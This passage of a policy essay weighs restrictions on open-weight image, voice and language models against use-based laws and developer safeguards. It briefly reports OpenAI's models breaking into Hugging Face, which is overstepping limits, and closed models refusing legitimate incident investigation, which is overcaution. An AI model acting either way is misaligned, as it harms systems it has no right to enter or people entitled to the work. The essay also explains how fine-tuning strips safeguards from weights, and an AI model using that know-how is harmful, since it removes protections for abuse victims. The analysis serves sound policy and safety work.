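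Platforms can automatically find known child abuse images by checking the digital fingerprint of each upload, a method called hash-matching. In November 2026, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, moved to make more sites use it. Under the tougher rules, pornography sites must check for known child abuse material, according to IBTimes UK's *Porn Sites Face Major Crackdown as UK Forces Platforms To Hunt Down* (2026). Fines can reach 10% of a company's global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Hash-matching should reduce repeated sharing, but it won't stop newly generated images.

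Governments have also shut down whole sites. In May 2026, after a CNN investigation, Dutch authorities took down Motherless, a pornography site where Strahler had several accounts. The US Justice Department seized websites that had published forged nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). A seizure ends public access to a large collection at once, but it doesn't remove copies that visitors have saved. It is also much harder when a site operates from a country whose police won't cooperate.

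Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act worry that platforms with only 48 hours to decide will delete lawful pictures to be safe, and that people will send false requests to silence others. If this happens often, the removal duty harms lawful users too, though less than losing access to an entire model would.

### Bans on undressing apps

App makers are easier to find than their users, and closing one app can affect thousands of users. In August 2024, the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 undressing websites under existing laws, including California's unfair competition law. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. Existing law had a real effect, but six sites remained, and an operator can reopen under another name.

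The federal removal duty is less effective against such sites. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer tools for undressing people in photographs, threatening penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC objected that the sites gave victims no way to request removal. A site could therefore comply by adding a request form and still offer the tool.

Britain has gone further and made the tools themselves illegal. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been an offence since 29 June 2026, punishable by up to three years in prison, to make, adapt or supply something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for that use. This clearly covers an app that advertises undressing, and probably a model fine-tuned for the purpose. It is much less likely to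 cover a general image generator that can make nudes. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown.

The offence covers acts abroad only if they are committed by British nationals or organisations formed under British law, which leaves out many foreign operators. The Home Office gave police guidance on it only in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), so it is too early to expect many convictions. EU legislators also agreed in 2026 to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems for making such images, but that ban is also too recent to judge.

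In the United States, Minnesota has passed its own ban on undressing technology, and xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for the apps or for xAI, but thinks the law is badly drafted, "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. Such bans are difficult to draft because a narrow one may miss general tools like Grok, which did much of the damage, and a broad one may prohibit lawful image editing.

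### What governments did about Grok

Grok is the best test of use-based rules applied to a closed model, because officials knew which company to approach and the company could change its service for everyone. In January 2026, after X users had used Grok to digitally undress large numbers of people, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked access to it. Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations of X. xAI restricted the feature within about three weeks of the misuse becoming widespread. We can't separate the effects of official action and bad publicity, but no court case could have worked as fast.

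The British government also brought an unused law into force. In June 2025, Parliament had made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, but ministers still had to set a date for the offence to take effect. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the Grok controversy prompted them to act. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*, more than seven months after the act became law and several weeks after the worst of the misuse. A better law would not have fixed this failure, which was due to politics and timing.

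Victims of abuse imagery made with Grok have sued xAI, and xAI has sued one of its users over such imagery (Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, 2026). The victims can sue a company that can pay damages, and xAI has account records that can help identify the user. Someone who makes the same image at home with Stable Diffusion leaves no such records.

The response only partly worked. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection still found banned content in September, but officials had a company they could press for further changes.

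### A laptop at home

Harmful use can be hard to detect when someone runs a model on his own computer. According to prosecutors, Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that made it better at producing sexual images, and generated hundreds of realistic pictures of children who don't exist. Investigators learned about it in October 2023 only because Meta, which owns Instagram, reported messages in which he had allegedly sent some of the pictures to a minor.

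Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending them to a minor. In August 2026 a federal appeals court agreed that the possession charge had to be dismissed. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and a 2002 decision that rejected the government's main arguments for banning images of virtual children. Judge Lee expressed "some concerns about the lines these cases draw", since AI images can now look almost exactly like photographs, but said that only the Supreme Court could change them.

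The ruling leaves the other charges in place, and governments can still punish people for possessing abuse images of real children, even at home. The Supreme Court may change the rule, and *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) argues that the Court needs to clarify the law for generative AI. But even if the possession that the ruling protects became a crime again, police would have no way to discover it on a private laptop.

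How much this gap matters depends on whether an image does harm before anyone shares it. DLA Piper's *Algorithm To Advantage* (2026) notes that British law treats it as harmful by then, because requesting an intimate image of someone is an offence even if nobody makes it. On that view, a fake of a classmate wrongs her even if nobody else sees it. But police in Britain, as in America, can't easily see what people do on home computers, so most such offences will go unpunished. A developer that ran the image generator on its own servers could have blocked the request or reported it. Use-based rules are therefore weakest against private use, which is also where withholding the weights of a new image generator could prevent the most harm.

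### AI voices on the telephone

Regulators have more points at which to intervene in fraud, because a scammer has to reach the victim and then move the money. In February 2024, weeks after robocalls in New Hampshire imitated President Biden's voice, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 telephone law. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent to use one in a robocall.

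The 1991 law lets recipients sue for $500 per unlawful call, and up to three times as much if the caller broke the law knowingly. This addresses Shavell's worry that people won't sue over small losses, since recipients needn't prove any loss and thousands can sue together. But suing only works against companies that can be found and can pay. A criminal abroad who imitates a grandchild's voice is already breaking fraud laws and won't be deterred by a rule about consent.

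Enforcement over the New Hampshire calls had mixed results. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind them, $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, a phone company that had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC's case against Kramer relied on a rule against falsifying the caller's number, so it didn't need the ruling on AI voices. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all state criminal charges. Kramer was an American who admitted arranging the calls, so this was an easier case than most phone scams.

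The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received about 55 billion robocalls in 2023 and about 53 billion in 2024, a fall of about 4%. These estimates include lawful calls, such as appointment reminders, and don't count AI voices separately, so they are almost no help in judging whether the ruling reduced voice-cloning scams.

### Making banks repay the victims

Britain has tried a different approach that doesn't depend on catching the scammer. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer to a criminal, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless that customer was vulnerable. It can also deduct up to £100.

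Banks fit Shavell's factors much better than scammers do, because banks can pay, can't disappear, and see patterns in payments that no single victim could notice. Splitting the cost also gives the receiving bank a reason to close accounts that criminals use to collect money. The rule works even if no one knows how many scammers use open-weight models.

Victims have probably recovered more of their money since the rule took effect. Before the rule, they got back roughly two-thirds of what they lost. In the first months after it took effect, banks returned nearly 90% of the losses it covers. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the second leaves out losses that fall outside the rule.

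The rule's effect on fraud itself is less clear. The trade body UK Finance recorded about 232,000 scams of this kind in 2023 and about 186,000 in 2024, a fall of a fifth. Losses barely moved, from about £460 million to £451 million, so the average loss rose from roughly £2,000 to £2,400. Most of 2024 came before the rule took effect, although banks had been preparing for it. In the first half of 2025 the number of cases fell again, but losses were about 12% higher than a year earlier. Some critics had feared that people would become careless once they knew that banks would repay them. The falling number of cases gives no sign of a large effect of that kind, but the rising losses show that the rule hasn't stopped the scams.

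Repaying a scam victim removes much of the harm, though not the distress, and other customers may bear some of the cost. But no company can give back what a victim of abuse imagery has lost. Use-based rules can therefore achieve more against fraud than against abuse imagery, even when they deter no one.

The British rule also doesn't cover payments abroad, or cases in which the victim first moves money to their own cryptocurrency account and then sends it to the scammer. The second gap is important because cryptocurrency investment scams accounted for about a third of all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. American banks generally don't have to refund a payment that the customer authorised, even if a scammer tricked the customer into making it. In September 2026, the FTC asked for public comment on whether to update its rule on impersonation scams to address how platforms optimise advertising,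 which may help scammers find victims, according to Newsroom America (2026).

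## When would a restriction on release be proportionate?

Laws on harmful use are least effective against someone who makes abuse imagery at home and never shares it. A government could try to close that gap by banning developers from publishing certain models, but a court might then have to decide whether the ban was justified. European and American courts apply different tests, but neither system requires a catastrophe, so preventing fraud or abuse imagery can be a sufficient aim. The government would have more difficulty showing that the ban would work and that no milder measure would be enough.

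The tests apply only to governments, so a company can withhold its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, without satisfying them.

### The European test

European courts assess proportionality with a four-step test that developed from German law. The restriction must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps achieve that aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work equally well. Finally, it must strike a fair balance between its benefits and the burden on the people it restricts. A restriction that fails any step is unlawful.

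The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, scientific research and the freedom to run a business. A developer could therefore invoke the proportionality test even if a court decided that model weights aren't a form of speech.

A 2014 ruling by the EU's highest court shows how the steps work. An EU law had required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications so that police could use them against serious crime. The court accepted the aim and found the law suitable, even though criminals could avoid it by communicating anonymously. But it struck the law down at the necessity step, largely because the law covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime. A ban on publishing weights would also restrict many people to hinder a few. By the court's reasoning, the ban could still be suitable if some offenders got around it, but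 its breadth would need a strong justification.

Whether a restriction passes the necessity step can depend on how a government describes its aim. Removal duties and criminal penalties are milder than restricting a model, and they may work about as well if the aim is to stop people from sharing fake sexual images, but they hardly help if the aim is to stop people from making the images at all. The case for restricting a model is far stronger under the second aim, but that aim is harder to defend in the United States when no real child appears in the images, because of the Anderegg ruling on private possession.

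### The American tests

American courts choose how strictly to review a law based on what it restricts. They usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, and intermediate scrutiny to one that burdens speech only as a side effect. If a law restricts neither speech nor another fundamental right, they ask only whether it has a rational basis, and nearly every law passes that test.

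| Test | Aim | Does it work? | Milder alternatives | Final weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European proportionality | Legitimate | Must help to achieve the aim | None may be equally effective | Benefits must justify the burden |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelling | Must be narrowly tailored to the aim | Must be the least restrictive effective means | No separate step |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Important, and unrelated to suppressing speech | Must advance the aim | May exist, if the law doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary | No separate step |
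| Rational basis | Legitimate | A plausible connection is enough | Irrelevant | No separate step |

Few laws survive strict scrutiny. In 2004 the Supreme Court left in place a block on a federal law meant to protect children from online pornography, because parents could use filtering software instead. A ban on releasing weights could fail for the same reason if a court thought that filtering the training data, or removing abusive models from model hosts, would work as well.

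### Are model weights speech?

It is unsettled whether the First Amendment protects the release of model weights, and the answer largely determines which test American courts would apply to a restriction. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) also calls the question unclear, but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems prudent, because a law with those protections has a better chance of surviving whichever way the courts decide.

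The argument that weights are speech goes back to the 1990s, when the US government restricted the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student, needed permission to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that his source code, the text that programmers write and read, was protected expression because cryptographers used it to explain ideas to one another. But Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the court withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again. The opinion has no legal force, though people still cite it for the slogan "code is speech".

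Rozenshtein thinks weights are different from source code because their main use is to control a machine. A programmer can read a page of Python, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading several billion numbers. He allows that a ban might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, much as a ban on a video game would violate players' rights, but he replies that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That reply doesn't address people who can't send their data to an outside server.

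Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that model weights can be protected speech even though people can't read them. A digital photograph is also a list of numbers that nobody can read without software, and the First Amendment protects it. Developers choose the text they train on, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis therefore compares a language model to an edited collection of other people's speech, which courts protect strongly.

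The comparison with a photograph is imperfect, because decoding a photograph yields the one picture someone took, while a language model can produce endless text that nobody composed. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, similarly argues that ChatGPT can express ideas that neither its developer nor its user ever held. He concludes that the First Amendment still applies to rules on such tools, but less strictly. Paradis also limits his argument to language models. It could plausibly extend to a generator trained on pictures, since pictures are speech too, but seems weaker for a model that copies the sound of a voice.

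Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), they think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They liken weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The court expressed no opinion on object code, so the case supports them less than they suggest.

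A 2001 Second Circuit decision is more favorable to a government. Federal law forbade people to distribute a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court presumed that the First Amendment covered both the source code and the object code, applied intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the ban because the ban targeted what the program made a computer do. A developer could therefore lose even if a court agreed that weights are speech.

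The most recent appeals ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), goes further and holds that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. The case concerned a New Jersey law against giving files for 3D-printing guns to residents who aren't licensed manufacturers. Under the ruling, courts must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. The judges didn't apply these factors to the gun files, because the company hadn't said enough about what the files contained.

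Under that approach, weights that a laboratory shares with other researchers for study might count as expression, but the same weights in an app that undresses people in photographs probably would not. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further signs that it is expressive. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026), and the Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

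Even if courts treat model weights as speech, a licensing system could still be lawful. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Under a 1965 Supreme Court ruling on film censorship, the censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must prove that it may forbid the film. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A recipe for a pandemic virus might meet that standard, but thousands of separate frauds probably would not. The test is close to a catastrophic-risk threshold, though it protects research papers rather than models.

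### Can the law burden everyone because some people misuse a model?

Most people who download an image generator never make abuse imagery, and the Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) is the main American obstacle to restricting everyone because of those who do. The Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show children even if no real child was involved. In the ruling's central sentence, included in the University of Virginia's archive of free speech rulings, the Court said the government may not "suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech". Saylor Academy's *Freedom of Speech and the Press* also quotes the Court's rule that a government can't ban speech just because it makes a crime more likely "at some indefinite future time".

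If weights are speech, a ban on a general image generator would run into both rules. Releasing the model makes later crimes more likely, but other people commit them, and the ban would also stop a lot of lawful art. The ruling is much less of an obstacle to restricting tools that imitate particular people, such as an add-on that makes a general model depict a real girl. According to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech*, none of the challengers objected to a separate ban on altered sexual images of identifiable children.

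The Court was more willing to burden lawful users in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in 2025, which concerned a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check that visitors were adults. SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* reports that the Court upheld the law by six votes to three because it burdened adults' speech only incidentally and survived intermediate scrutiny. Howe (2025), in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, explains that Justice Kagan wanted strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults based on what they wanted to see.

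Supporters of restriction can cite Paxton to argue that a law may sometimes burden lawful users to protect others. But an adult in Texas can still visit an age-restricted site after proving their age, whereas nobody outside the developer can download a withheld model. The ruling therefore supports an age check or vetted access more than it supports a ban on publication.

### Video recorders, guns and internet connections

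American courts have also had to decide when the maker of a general-purpose tool is liable for what customers do with it. In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected film studios' claim that Sony was liable for people who copied television programmes with its video recorders, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. In 2005 it allowed a claim against the file-sharing company Grokster because the company had encouraged its users to infringe copyright.

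In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, meaning it either encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). All the justices agreed on the outcome, but Justice Sotomayor thought other grounds for liability should remain, as AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the decision as completing a trio of landmark cases that began with one about the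 video recorder.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of helping dealers who sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided and abetted those sales. A 2005 law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns. No such law protects AI developers, but the Court's reasoning may still help them, because it required more for aiding and abetting than a company's knowledge that some customers would misuse its product.

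The developer of a general language model resembles Sony in 1984, while someone who fine-tunes a model to undress people in photographs offers a tool made for a harmful use. The developer of an image generator trained on explicit material falls between the two. The generator can make lawful pornography, but a developer who advertised how well it depicts celebrities naked would look more like Grokster.

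These cases concern who is liable after harm occurs, and Cox and the two earlier copyright cases are about copyright law. They don't prevent a legislature from banning a tool in advance, as Congress did with software for unlocking DVDs. But the distinction between a general tool and a tailored one also matters for proportionality, because banning a tool with almost no lawful use takes little away from lawful users.

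### Could a government enforce a ban?

A government can order a developer within its territory not to publish a model, but suppressing a published model or stopping a foreign developer from publishing one is much harder. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. No American law could have required Moonshot to get permission before releasing it.

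MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." MacCarthy compares this with the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns and child abuse imagery even though some people ignore the bans. He calls a blanket ban on open models "a terrible idea" and instead proposes banning models that fail safety tests, mainly through orders to model hosts and cloud companies. He accepts that foreign companies and data centres are a problem and wants the United States to negotiate with China about them.

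How well orders to cloud companies can restrict a model depends on its size. At two bytes per parameter, Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up about 1.7 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs roughly 670 gigabytes at one byte each, so most people who want to run the full model have to rent a server. Such orders could therefore restrict large text models reasonably well, but they would hardly affect small image generators, for which the evidence of everyday harm is strongest.

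Whether a restriction is proportionate also depends on the offender. Peng's argument is convincing for scam gangs in Southeast Asia, which already operate beyond the reach of American police, but much less so for a 15-year-old in Ohio who wants a fake nude of a classmate and will give up if the first page of search results doesn't help. A ban that stopped only people like him would still protect many victims.

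*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, argues more pessimistically that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication. It notes that American export controls have exempted published weights. By contrast, Khawam describes how the Commerce Department required a licence in June 2026 before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. No company could switch off published weights, so a restriction should be enforced before the first release, when only one company has the files.

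### What would people lose?

The fair balance step requires some estimate of what open weights are worth. The best figures on cost come from the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), they compared the prices, test scores and use of language models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Open-weight models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones when they came out and cost 87% less to run, yet they handled only about 20% of the work. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open-weight model was as good and cheaper. (Nagle has also worked for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.)

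The $25 billion measures savings that customers had not yet made, though people often cite it as the value of open models. The other numbers give a rough estimate of actual savings. If open-weight models do 20% of the work at 13% of the price, and closed models would otherwise do that work at full price, customers save about 17% of what they would have spent. This estimate could be too high, because some customers would buy less at the full price, or too low, because competition from open-weight models may already have pushed down the price of closed ones. A later analysis by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put the open-weight share at about a third by late 2025, which suggests that the competition was growing.

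OpenRouter's customers mostly use open-weight models through companies that host them. If a developer licensed its weights to a few competing hosts instead of publishing them, those customers might keep much of the saving, but people who need the weights themselves would not.

Scientists often need access to a model's weights for their research. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 250 publications that used language models in ways that required such access. It identified seven of these uses, including fine-tuning models and examining their internal workings. It does not show how many of the projects would have been impossible if developers had given the weights only to approved researchers.

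The evidence on privacy is less direct. An open-weight model can let a hospital keep patient records in-house, but that is of little use if the model is bad at medicine. In 2025, researchers at Harvard Medical School tested models on 70 difficult cases from a medical journal. The open-weight Llama 3.1 included the right diagnosis among its suggestions in 70% of them, compared with 64% for the closed GPT-4. A hospital could therefore keep its data private without giving up accuracy, at least compared with GPT-4, but the study didn't measure how many hospitals do this or whether their patients benefit.

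Open weights can also help people whose legitimate work a closed model would refuse. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that the closed models refused a large part of the work because their safeguards classified it as dangerous. This is a single case, but it shows a benefit of open weights that a cheaper closed model wouldn't provide.

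All of these benefits come from text models, so they don't justify releasing an image generator. They also come from open-weight models as a group. If a government blocked one of ten similar models, most of that model's lawful users would switch to another, as would most scammers. A fair comparison is between the harm that one restriction would prevent and the benefit it would destroy, and both may be tiny.

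### Three hypothetical releases

Suppose three European developers each want to publish a model, and a new law forbids it but still lets them run the models on their own servers. The table shows how the four steps would probably turn out for each model. All details of the models are invented.

| Step | Video generator trained on explicit material | Voice-cloning model | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
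| Legitimate aim | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Suitability | Passes, if no available model can do the same | Doubtful | Fails |
| Necessity | Passes for this version, fails for a version without explicit training data | Fails | Fails |
| Fair balance | Passes | Probably fails | Fails |

The video generator can turn one ordinary photograph into a realistic explicit video on a laptop. No downloadable tool does this nearly as well. The law is meant to stop people from making such videos of anyone who hasn't consented, and withholding the weights would clearly help. It would help much less if a foreign company published an equally good model a month later, so the government should have to review the ban if that happens.

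At the necessity step, the developer could argue that criminal law already punishes offenders, but prosecution works poorly against someone who never shares the video. The developer has a better argument if it can filter explicit images out of the training data and retrain the model. The second generation of Stable Diffusion suggests that this can sharply reduce misuse, though Alibaba's Wan shows that filtering doesn't always work. If testers found the filtered version hard to misuse, a ban on publishing it would be unnecessary, but the ban on the original version would still pass.

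The fair balance also favours the ban. Adults who want to make lawful explicit videos would have to pay to use the developer's own service and give up some privacy, but the people in the abusive videos have a far stronger complaint. A ban would be harder to justify for a generator that made only still images of the kind Stable Diffusion 1.5 already makes, because it would prevent almost no harm to weigh against even a small loss to lawful users.

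In the United States, the legality of the same ban would depend heavily on whether weights are speech. If they are, a law that applies to a model because of its explicit training images restricts speech based on content, much of which is lawful. The government would then probably face strict scrutiny and have to overcome the 2002 Ashcroft ruling. If weights are purely functional, the ban would need only a rational basis and would easily survive.

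A ban on releasing the voice-cloning model, which can imitate anyone from ten seconds of speech, would have the legitimate aim of preventing fraud. But it might not help much, because scammers can already use commercial services and older open-weight models. European courts don't require a large effect, and they might accept the ban as suitable if this model were clearly more convincing. Necessity is a bigger problem, because rules that make banks delay suspicious payments or repay victims are milder and don't depend on which model the scammer used. Even if a ban prevented half of the roughly $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams in 2025, it would save only about $2.5 million a year.

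A restriction would also burden people who are losing their voices to motor neurone disease. They can use cloning to keep speaking in a voice their families recognise, and a model on their own device works without an internet connection. Many could use a closed service instead, but the government would need better evidence of harm before imposing even this change on them. It might have such evidence if every commercial service checked for consent and police kept finding the same downloaded model on scammers' computers.

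The general language model writes somewhat better than existing open-weight models and has no new dangerous abilities. A ban meant to reduce fraud would fail the suitability test if scammers could keep using the models they have. It would fail the necessity test for the same reason as the ban on voice cloning. It would also fail the fair balance test, since it would take a useful model from companies, researchers and hospitals while barely reducing fraud. A ban on all new language models would do little better, because the old ones would remain available.

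The verdict could change if the same model gave amateurs real help with making a biological weapon and no model already available did. Withholding it would then be suitable, and the next question would be whether a milder measure, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could prevent the attacks equally well. The same test applies, and catastrophic harm alone would not satisfy it. The restriction is easier to justify here because people have fewer substitutes for the model and victims have fewer ways to recover.

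The government has to justify a restriction, so missing evidence counts against restricting. Nobody knows what share of scammers use open-weight models, so a government that banned one because of fraud would have trouble showing that the ban helped. EU law allows precautionary measures before the science is complete, but they must be based on a risk assessment, not a guess. That exception suits the video generator, because nobody can measure its misuse before release and copies will spread widely afterwards. It suits fraud less well, because police could get the missing evidence from computers they have already seized.

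## What can be asked of developers and model hosts short of withholding weights?

A ban on publishing a model is hard to justify if a milder measure would prevent about as much harm. Developers can filter the training data, train the model to forget harmful material, test how easily someone can undo those safeguards, and release the model in stages. Model hosts can refuse to distribute versions made for abuse. People with enough skill and patience can get around all these measures once they have the weights, so the value of the measures depends on how many other people they stop.

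### Safeguards in the weights

Users can switch off a separate filter that checks a model's pictures, so a lasting safeguard has to be in the weights.

Developers can filter explicit pictures out of a model's training data. Software scores each picture for how likely it is to be explicit, and the developer discards those that score above a chosen limit. A model trained on the rest has learned little about depicting sex or naked bodies, so anyone who wants such pictures has to collect examples and fine-tune the model on them. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will always get around the filter, so it only makes misuse more work.

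How well filtering a model's training data hinders misuse depends on the filter. Filtering seems to have hindered misuse of Stable Diffusion's second generation but not of Wan, Alibaba's video model. Alibaba did not answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked how it had filtered Wan's data, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was too lenient or whether filtering works less well for video.

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover that its training data was badly filtered only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. The filtering itself can require little computing. In one experiment with text models, it took less than 1% of the computing used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

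Developers can also use "unlearning", which means training a finished model further so that it loses a particular ability and keeps the others. With most current methods, a cleverly worded prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring the ability back. Kamachee and colleagues cite a better result from 2025, in which Abdalla and colleagues made image generators resist up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit material. The models could still learn from harmless pictures.

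A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. If each step takes a second, 2,500 steps take about 42 minutes. The figure may also be optimistic, because it comes from the method's own inventors, and the best defences that outside testers have attacked lasted only several hundred steps. (Those outside tests weren't specific to image generators.)

Having to spend forty-two minutes of computing to remove a model's safeguards won't deter a hobbyist who enjoys modifying models. A teenager may give up at the first error message, but can also download the hobbyist's altered version. Safeguards in the weights therefore protect far more people if model hosts refuse to distribute versions that remove them.

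### Testing and staged release

Developers usually test a model by giving it prompts and examining its replies. This misses the main danger of an open-weight model, because offenders mostly use altered versions. A better test is for the developer to fine-tune its own model on explicit pictures, as an offender would, and record how many examples, how much time and how much money it takes to make the safeguards fail. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with hostile fine-tuning before publishing it, and Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported doing so.

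Passing such a test is limited evidence that a safeguard will hold after release. A safeguard that survives one kind of fine-tuning can fail when the attacker changes the training data or the size of each adjustment to the weights. Attackers can also merge two models or cut out parts of one, and researchers have hardly studied how well safeguards withstand those methods. Failing the test is more informative, because if a video generator makes explicit clips after ten minutes of fine-tuning, the developer can't claim that its safeguards will do much after release.

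In a staged release, the developer can first let people fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers and see what they attempt. If thousands of them try to turn photographs of clothed people into nudes, the developer knows it should use unlearning to try to remove that ability before it publishes the weights. This monitoring ends at publication, and it can also miss the worst users, who may prefer to wait for the weights.

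Developers have technical options between hosting a model and publishing it in full. They can publish most of the model and keep some layers on their own server, but attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small. They could also encrypt the published model so that it runs only on inputs they have processed, but existing methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and even Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million.

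### What the developers of video models disclose

Kamachee and colleagues searched the technical reports and licences of ten popular open-weight video generators for mentions of these measures. They wrote to all the developers and received one short reply, about the model CogVideoX.

| Measure | Models out of ten | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering explicit training data | 2 | One sentence for Wan; an unspecified procedure for CogVideoX, mentioned only by email |
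| Unlearning or resistance to tampering | 0 | None |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 | At least a paragraph for Nvidia's Cosmos; an unspecified procedure for CogVideoX, again by email |
| Testing after hostile fine-tuning | 0 | None |
| Staged release | 0 | None |
| A licence term against intimate images made without consent | 5 | From one sentence to two sections |

Licence terms that prohibit harmful uses are the most common measure and the least burdensome, but they are also the least effective, since a person who makes abuse imagery at home is unlikely to worry about a licence. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

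A developer may have done more than it reported, or may have reported it in another language, since Kamachee and colleagues searched only English reports and some of the companies are based where English isn't the official language. Disclosure also doesn't appear to be a reliable guide to safety in their data on use. Cosmos, the only model with a substantial account of testing for sexual content, had 6.0% of the search hits on ordinary Reddit forums and 0.1% on explicit ones. But on Civitai and the archive of Civitai's models, Cosmos's share of explicit models was almost as high as its share of ordinary ones. Mochi 1, whose developer reported nothing, had low explicit shares in both places, though people may have found it less suitable for explicit video for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

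Better disclosure would let researchers find out which safeguards work. Few companies will disclose this information on their own, because doing so invites criticism that their silent competitors avoid. A rule requiring every developer of an image or video generator to publish its filtering method and test results would remove that disadvantage without restricting lawful users.

### Why fraud and spam are harder to prevent this way

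Software can recognise explicit images without information about who made them or why, so a developer can find them in the training data, remove them and test whether the model can still produce them. Most people who use a general video generator don't need this ability.

A scam email contains the same kind of sentences as an honest one. To keep a model from learning to write that an invoice is overdue and the supplier has changed banks, the developer would have to remove much ordinary business correspondence from the training data. The model would then be useless to accountants who write such emails. Unlearning, which removes an ability after training, has the same problem. Testing a model after hostile fine-tuning adds little, because scammers often don't need to fine-tune.

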